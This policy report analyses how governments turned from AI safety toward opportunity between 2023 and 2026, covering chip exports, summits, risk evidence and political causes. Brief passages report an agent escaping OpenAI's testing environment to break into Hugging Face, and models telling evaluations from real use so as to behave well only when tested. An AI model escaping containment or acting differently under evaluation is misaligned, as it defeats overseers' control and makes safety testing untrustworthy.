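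A developer is strongly tempted to skip the tests only if it thinks a three-month lead matters more than the harm they would prevent. A developer that expected a serious chance of losing control would test anyway, because it would be among the victims. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, a question governments had not settled in 2023 either.

### Selling chips to a rival

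Export policy is a good test of how seriously the US government took the race. Training AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. If the government feared losing its lead, it could protect it by withholding those chips from China, without relaxing any safety rules at home.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May, after protests from industry and allies, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dropping the rule fits the race argument reasonably well, because the rule would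 also have restricted sales to friendly countries.

Chip sales to China are much harder to reconcile with a race against it. The US government halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet American limits, then allowed them again three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Trump then agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff for the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

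By 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two chipmakers had requested. ABC News reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) that the buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The approvals covered about 430 times as many chips as the 2,048 of an older type on which DeepSeek had trained V3. Three people told the technology news site The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

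Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China itself was limiting imports through case-by-case licences while Chinese chipmakers took over the market, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

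Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling to China preserves American influence, while restrictions help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes both positions. China's import limits weaken Huang's case, because a government that is deliberately replacing American chips is unlikely to let itself depend on them. The limits also mean that refusing sales would have denied China fewer chips than were approved for sale.

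The government tightened its policy in November 2026, during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had also been renting out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. Under a new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, going by Nvidia's published speeds. The 512 chips of roughly the same speed that DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning would fall below the limit, but the 2,048 it used for V3 would exceed it.

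The day after officials announced the rule, Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive but returned as chief executive before the end of the month. He then admitted to congressional investigators that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

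Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now", he said, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The administration had therefore treated a few thousand hours of safety paperwork a year as a threat to America's lead while approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to its main rival. It had not given up on the race, since it still kept the most advanced chips off the Chinese market. But officials used "race" to mean both building the most capable AI and selling the most American technology, and chip sales that help an American company do the second can also help China catch up in the first.

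## International AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments held four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. About three times as many countries and organisations signed the last declaration as the first. Promises about catastrophic risk peaked at the second summit, in Seoul, and the two later summits added almost nothing to them. In 2026 the United States and China also held direct talks on AI risks, separately from the summits.

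| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Stated purpose | Understand and manage the risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Inclusive and sustainable AI in the public interest | Spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries |
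| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); 16 companies | About 60, including China but not the US or the UK | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China |
| Commitments on severe risk | Study the risks together | Companies to set risk thresholds and halt development if they cannot stay below them | None new | None new; support for voluntary measures by industry |
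| Follow-up | Another summit within a year | Companies to publish safety frameworks before Paris | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs | Voluntary projects on access, science and trusted AI |

The agenda had started to widen before Paris. At Seoul, the organisers dropped "safety" from the summit's title, and leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety.

### How France changed the agenda

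France settled the title and themes of its summit in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, organised the work around five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of the trust theme.

The Paris summit was also much bigger, with more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The larger guest list helped Macron attract investors but made it harder to agree on anything specific.

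EU governments received a copy of the French summit's declaration, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. Its signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety was one of seven qualities. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. The text did not address weapons, catastrophic harm or loss of human control. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to have shared risk thresholds by the French summit, but none appeared.

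The practical measures were on other subjects. CSIS listed a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and more attention to energy use, though without substantial commitments. Some European officials thought the results so limited that they considered asking for the summits to end.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

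China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted that the two countries apparently had opposite reasons for not signing.

Twycross (2025), a British minister answering a question in the House of Lords, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

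Many people doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, struggled to see what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with Washington. A Downing Street spokesman denied this, saying "This isn't about the US", as quoted in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025).

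Britain was right that the Paris declaration avoided the hard questions about security. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was hardly more specific about national security or global governance. That makes it more likely that other considerations, such as relations with a new American administration, also influenced Britain's decision in Paris.

The US government did not officially explain its refusal. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government, by contrast, publicly asked for a tougher text on security, but neither government defended the Bletchley agenda in its objections.

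### Vance's argument

JD Vance, the US vice president, gave the fullest account of American thinking in a speech on 11 February. He told the leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued as follows:

- AI could bring a new industrial revolution, with large gains in jobs, health care and national security.
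- The industry is young, so excessive regulation now could kill it before the gains arrive.
- The companies that ask for safety rules are often established ones that would benefit from keeping competitors out, so governments should be suspicious of such requests.
- Countries should therefore adopt rules that encourage AI and build the power plants and chip factories it needs.

Vance added that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, comparing it to chaining a country to a master. Near the end he acknowledged that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

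Vance supported the second step of his argument by criticising two European laws from other fields, the GDPR, which covers privacy, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Small firms may well find the GDPR expensive, as he said, but he gave no example of a rule on dangerous AI capabilities that had stopped anyone from building anything.

Suspicion of large companies is reasonable and a good reason to check who gains from a proposed rule, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger is real. In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage agreed that governments should guard against capture by industry but pointed out that people outside the big companies were giving the same warnings. He had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, and he noted that company staff had little to gain by raising the alarm under the new administration. He took Vance's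 remarks to mean that any safety rules should be light and aimed at the most extreme risks.

Vance closed by comparing AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which is dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

Other leaders moved in the same direction, though not as far. Macron, who spoke after Vance had left, also wanted to cut red tape, but he argued that some regulation was necessary because people would reject AI they could not trust, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025).

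### The critics and the hosts' reply

Safety researchers were very disappointed with the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Their main complaint was that governments were paying less attention to the dangers of AI even though systems had become far more capable since Bletchley. Researchers still discussed loss of control in Paris, but mostly at side events. A week earlier, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other contributors had published the first International AI Safety Report.

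The hosts replied that earlier summits had neglected most of the world. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit with Macron, said that governance also means ensuring access to AI, above all for developing countries that lack computing power, skills, data and money. Tasioulas, who was not an organiser, also welcomed the shift in focus from existential threats to work, human rights and inclusion.

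The hosts had a point about who had taken part in earlier summits. A country with no frontier developer has little say in how OpenAI tests a model, but it has a strong interest in whether its workers lose their jobs or its hospitals can afford the technology. It also has an interest in avoiding a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, and it would probably have fewer resources to cope with one. Access and jobs were good reasons to expand the agenda, but they don't explain why the declaration contained no new commitment on severe risk.

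### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Several companies waited until just before the Paris summit to publish the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released a draft. By the end of the year, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, including ten of the original 16. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, and China's Zhipu.ai were among those that had not.

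A 60% compliance rate is poor for a promise that each company could keep by writing a document on its own terms. Still, the 12 that complied included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which matter most because they build the most capable models. The rush in February suggests that a public deadline can influence companies even when nobody can penalise them.

The hosts made little use of the companies' frameworks in Paris. CSIS observed that none of the companies presented its framework at the summit, and that they talked about innovation and showed new products instead. Nobody at the summit publicly examined whether the frameworks were any good, and outside researchers later found them mostly vague.

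### What New Delhi agreed

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and organised it around "people, planet and progress". One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while the others covered subjects such as skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing.

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations supported the declaration, including the United States, Britain, China, France and the European Union. They agreed that AI's benefits should be widely shared and that secure, trustworthy and robust systems help to build public confidence. They offered very little on severe risk. They recognised the importance of better understanding the security aspects of AI, and supported technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. The projects they launched, such as a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, were also voluntary.

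The Trump administration still opposed international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still support the declaration because it created no such governance. The long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of agreement on safety.

AI developers also promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, so that governments could better understand its effects on jobs, and to improve testing in languages other than English. Better testing could close a safety gap, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But the developers set no deadline comparable to the one at Seoul, and did not promise to stop building a model that was too dangerous.

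### The United States and China resume talks

China signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but a summit of dozens of countries was a poor place for China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, to settle matters between them. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments reportedly narrowed their AI agenda to three risks, one of which was unexpected failures or loss of control, according to Fudan University in Shanghai.

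American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration held its first official dialogue with China on AI in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In the same week, Trump told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

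Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too. Hours later Xi told him that AI must remain "always under human control". It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The United States and China announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned another exchange on AI in November. But three days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported.

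An incident channel is modest but useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network on its own, as one broke into Hugging Face that summer, a quick message might stop China from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government. But governments can only report incidents they know about, and they often depend on companies to tell them. Amodei had proposed a more ambitious plan to the UN Security Council, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways to verify them and then a global alert system. The United States and China agreed on a version of the alert system without the verification.

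Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought it would be hard for the United States and China to go much further. She said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete.

### What Trump said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Their third meeting of the year lasted about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

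Trump sounded quite different later that day, when he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured regulating AI and would work on reasonable rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026). The two statements from Shenzhen are compatible, because a president can oppose a global regulator and still make a deal with one rival. The interview is much harder to reconcile with his refusal in September to work with Xi at all. China's account of the meeting mentioned closer communication and human control but no specific rules, as News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) pointed out.

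The most concrete result was an agreement, reported by Bessent on 20 November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

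Much depends on what "involved" and "major" mean. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target that a machine chose is involved but has little control. Neither country can easily check the software in the other's weapons. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

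## Which risk assessments the new policies relied on

In the main arguments of six central texts, politicians and advisers wrote about growth, competition and administrative costs. They cited no assessment of catastrophic risk, although several existed by early 2025. Governments did not try to justify the turn by showing that a catastrophe had become less likely.

### What the official texts cite

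| Text | Evidence cited | What it contains on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Draghi report, September 2024 | Mostly economic data; no risk assessment in the main passages on AI | Not discussed; criticises EU laws aimed at "potential risks" |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | 19 footnotes, mostly on skills, computing and adoption | Calls for protection from "the most significant risks" and support for AISI, but gives no estimate |
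| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | None | Not discussed |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Earlier summits and international agreements | Not discussed; the only specific risk is to reliable information |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 30 footnotes, mostly laws and presidential orders | Warns of weapons and cyber risks "in the near future", but gives no estimate |
| Digital Omnibus proposal, November 2025 | Consultations and the Commission's own analysis | Not discussed; promises not to lower existing protection |

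Of the 30 footnotes in America's AI Action Plan, 24 refer to statutes or to presidential orders and memoranda. The only technical study cited is about detecting deepfakes in legal evidence. The White House also cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but only to ask for the removal of references to subjects such as misinformation. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

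The White House gave no source for its warning about weapons and cyberattacks. It still took the danger seriously enough to order tests of frontier models, and *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists that decision first among promising recommendations. But the White House never estimated how large the danger was, so it could not weigh the danger against the benefits of deregulation.

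Matt Clifford cited a wider range of sources in the plan he wrote for the UK government, including a study of cybersecurity competitions in American high schools. He took his estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030 from a report on Google's impact in the UK. But he named no expert or study to support his most important judgements, that experts "on balance, expect rapid progress to continue" and that investing too little seemed much riskier than investing too much.

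British ministers did not think the risk was low. In the July 2024 statement commissioning the plan, they also announced their next steps on regulating frontier AI (UK Parliament, 2024). In January 2025 the UK government responded to Clifford's recommendation on AISI by promising to consult on a law against "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models, and said it intended to give AISI a basis in statute. Ministers had split opportunity and risk into separate projects, and they went ahead with the first but postponed the second.

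In his report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi presented AI as a chance for Europe to make up for its failings in innovation and productivity. Collison, in *Draghi on Europe*, quotes his complaint that many EU laws take a "precautionary approach". According to heise online, he nevertheless considered the aims of the AI Act praiseworthy. He asked for a thorough assessment of how digital regulation affects small companies, but not for a similar study of the dangers the regulation was meant to prevent.

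A year later Draghi wanted to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks" of those rules, as Euronews reported. This is also a precautionary argument, but it applies the caution to regulation.

The European Commission did no impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and argued that there were no policy options worth comparing. But there was at least one other option, since Parliament and the Council later replaced the Commission's flexible start date for the high-risk rules with fixed dates. The Commission also proposed to end its own power to give codes of practice for general-purpose models EU-wide validity, which was a policy choice about how to govern the most capable models.

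The Commission relied mainly on internal analysis and consultations, including two rounds that drew more than 1,200 responses. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, less than one euro per person in the EU, but did not compare this with an estimate of the harm from a delay. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) found that the wider deregulation programme lacked rigorous analysis of its expected effects and was too focused on catching up with rivals.

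The most surprising omission was in Paris, where signatories at the AI Action Summit (2025) did not mention the International AI Safety Report. Experts had written the report for these summits and published it less than two weeks earlier. Yet the signatories named science as one of their three main principles and reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel at the United Nations.

### Four positions on the risk

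Officials who favour light regulation can hold very different views about catastrophe, and different evidence should change their minds.

None of the six texts claims that the risk is low, either because models will not gain dangerous abilities or because people will easily contain them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, came closer in August 2025, when he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were performing about equally well, whereas the pessimists had expected one to improve itself and leave the others far behind. This is some evidence against a single runaway system, but it does not show whether several equally capable models could each help someone make a pathogen.

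Another position is that the risk is real but too uncertain to regulate. Gavin Newsom came close to this view when he vetoed SB 1047 and asked for rules based on evidence. Anyone who wants to wait because there is too little information should want to collect more. Trump's decision to order tests by CAISI fits this position, but his decision to end companies' reports fits it badly.

A policymaker could also accept that the risk is real but believe that falling behind would be worse. After the release of DeepSeek-R1, Sacks argued roughly this when he defended the revocation of Biden's order. To support this argument, a government would have to estimate how much a rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe and how much it increases the chance of losing the race. No government published such a comparison in these texts.

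Finally, a government may leave the risk out entirely. Executive Order 14179 takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register and is compatible with any of the other three positions. Such an omission shows what a government wanted to emphasise, but it is weak evidence of what its officials believed.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a report on the state of the science, and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed on 29 January 2025. The contributors included an expert panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

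The International AI Safety Report reviewed published research on general-purpose AI and included no new experiments. It sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and explained how strong the evidence was for each. It recommended no policies, which made it easier for governments with different views to support it.

They agreed that existing systems could not cause loss of control but disagreed about how likely it was over the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The evidence on biological weapons was more concrete. Researchers had found that some new models could write better instructions for making pathogens and toxins than people with doctorates, but it was unclear how much these would help someone who lacked laboratory skills.

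Bengio and colleagues described the problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose a rule that proves useless, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may act too late. This dilemma supports cheap measures that produce information or can be reversed, such as testing and reporting, much more than it supports a long ban on development or the view that no precautions are necessary.

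British officials knew the report, because its secretariat was part of AISI. Clifford published his plan 16 days before the full edition, but he could have cited the interim one. In the EU, Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which covers several of the same dangers. The report may well have influenced European policy through him, although his involvement in both does not prove that the Commission relied on it.

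### The open-weight report and the expert surveys

The clearest case of a government using its own risk assessment came before the turn. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its findings in July 2024.

NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model poses beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to permanently rule them out. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict access to model weights if the danger became serious enough.

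A year later, the White House encouraged open models and asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. It did not cite NTIA's report. The policy is consistent with half of the agency's advice, because NTIA had not wanted restrictions at that point. CAISI's tests could supply some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, but Trump had ended the companies' reports, which would have been another useful source of warnings.

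Governments could also consult surveys of experts, though these measure opinion and cannot settle how dangerous AI is. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

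The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert's estimate was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together.

Even the lower figure, a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. That would justify considerable spending on a measure that clearly reduced the risk, but the surveys do not show which measures would do that.

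### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-developed optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI was comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new capability does not change the world by itself, because companies must turn it into products and organisations must learn to use them, which is slow where mistakes are dangerous. They conclude that society has time to notice problems and adapt. However, attackers can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation such as a hospital to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can use the same tools and often get them first. This is a good reply for cybersecurity,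 where a company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, but a weaker one for biology, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that intelligence alone does not give a system power. A system also needs access to money, machines and networks, which people can limit. They described ways to keep control without perfectly aligning a model's goals with human ones. Developers can give an AI system only the permissions it needs, monitor its actions and build in automatic shutdowns. Critics answer that companies under competitive pressure may grant too much access, because an agent with more permissions is more useful. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records lost out. That outcome depended partly on regulators who could take unsafe cars off the road.

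They also argued that the best place to stop misuse is often outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can detect thousands of suspicious messages. The same reasoning supports the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which the White House wanted to enforce more strictly. But some attacks have no such reliable checkpoint, so the argument is stronger for adding outside defences than for removing safeguards from models.

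Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, governments should avoid drastic measures that would do great harm if the fear proved mistaken. Confining advanced AI to a few approved companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems. A pessimist could reply that doing too little might be the more drastic choice, because extinction is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to make society more resilient, which would help whether or not the pessimists are right.

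This is a serious argument against licensing or a ban, but it does not support the whole turn from safety to opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to fund research on risks, monitor failures and treat collecting evidence as a goal in itself. Requiring each company to spend a few hundred hours a year on reporting fits that programme quite well.

The essay also appeared in April 2025, too late to explain most of the turn. By then Draghi and Clifford had published their reports, Trump had revoked Biden's order and the Paris summit was over. The White House later argued, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had, that slow adoption was holding back AI's benefits. However, it did not cite them, and many economists had made the same point about earlier technologies.

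### What later tests found

Some of the later evidence was available before governments had finished changing their policies. In May 2025, two months before the White House published its plan, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training build such weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the safeguards.

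AISI reported rapid progress in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models it tested completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

Bengio and colleagues published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. They reported that several developers had added safeguards in 2025, for much the same reason as Anthropic. They also reported that an AI agent had finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, and that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in real attacks. The experts still disagreed about how likely loss of control was. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the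 report, including Britain and China. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition, did not back the second.

These findings make it harder to argue that the risk of misuse is low, especially in cybersecurity. They are less decisive about biology, because most tests measure written answers and plans, while growing a dangerous virus also takes practical skill, materials and time. By 2026 governments had much better reasons to find out how much a particular rule would reduce the danger, but they still did not know, so the argument from uncertainty partly holds.

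In the summer of 2026, an agent escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. This was a more direct test of whether people can stay in control by limiting access, and the limits failed at one of the world's leading developers. An optimist can fairly reply that the damage was small, that better security might have prevented it, and that engineers make other technologies safe by learning from such failures. This works as long as the failures remain small enough to learn from. People who expect a catastrophe think that a much more capable system might do irreversible harm the first time its developers lose control of it, and a minor incident cannot show which side is right.

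The second report also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a model might behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. A reassuring result in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same result would have been in 2024.

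## Why governments changed course: political and economic explanations

Governments did not base the turn on evidence that AI had become safer, so its causes are probably political and economic. At least eight explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about when and where policy should have changed.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Change of US government | Policy changes after January 2025, first and most in the United States |
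| Donors and appointees | Officials go beyond their party's promises in ways that benefit their backers |
| Lobbying | Rules loosen after lobbying grows, and in the ways companies asked for |
| Weak growth and tight budgets | Countries with the slowest growth turn first |
| Investment boom | Governments compete for data centres, whatever they think about safety |
| US trade pressure | The EU loosens the rules that burden American companies most, soon after threats |
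| Fading alarm | Concern falls while nothing goes wrong and returns after an incident |
| Correction of excessive caution | The strictest rules loosen most, once they have done visible harm |

### The election and the Republican platform

Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 explains why the United States revoked Biden's AI order two months later. Trump had opposed the order almost from the start, promising a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024).

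The Republican Party adopted the promise in its July 2024 platform. Grant notes in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* that it appears in the chapter on the economy. But the platform also accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party was probably not responding to public demand, since AI was not yet a top concern for voters, according to Fortune (2024).

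Politicians in Europe and California were already changing course when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, so his victory could at most have encouraged them. By then France had chosen the themes of its AI summit, British ministers had commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Mario Draghi had published his report on European competitiveness. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, had vetoed the state's AI safety bill that September.

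### Investors in the White House

Trump took advice from several technology investors. The best known, venture capitalist David Sacks, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and one of the three officials in charge of reviewing Biden's AI policies. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt* reports that The New York Times found Sacks or his firm, Craft Ventures, had 438 investments in companies that present themselves as AI companies.

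Sacks received waivers from the conflict-of-interest rules. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" (Michigan Public, 2025). Sacks replied that a newspaper had spent months pursuing accusations without evidence, according to The Block's *David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025).

Technology executives also gave money. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

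Trump promised to revoke Biden's order about a year before he appointed Sacks, so Sacks cannot be the reason for the promise. Trump may well have chosen him because they already agreed. Investors and executives more plausibly influenced later decisions that the platform had not mentioned, such as chip sales to China and the campaign against state AI laws. *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman met Trump at the White House on 10 December 2025 and pressed for more exports of AI chips. Trump signed his order against state AI laws the next day. Officials must have started writing it well before the meeting, so the timing is better evidence of the industry's access to Trump than of its influence on that order.

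### Lobbying in Washington

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted the federal lobbyists who disclosed work on AI.

| Year | Lobbyists working on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Nearly four-fifths of the growth in the number of lobbyists after 2022 came while Biden was president, when he issued his AI order and sixteen companies made their safety promises at Seoul. Lobbyist numbers therefore rose both while policy was tightening and while it was loosening, so they cannot explain the change on their own.

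The figures are also a rough measure of pressure against safety rules. Tanglis and O'Grady counted anyone who mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres even once, and most of them lobbied on other subjects too. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the lobbying activity in 2025, but most of it came from outside the technology industry. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

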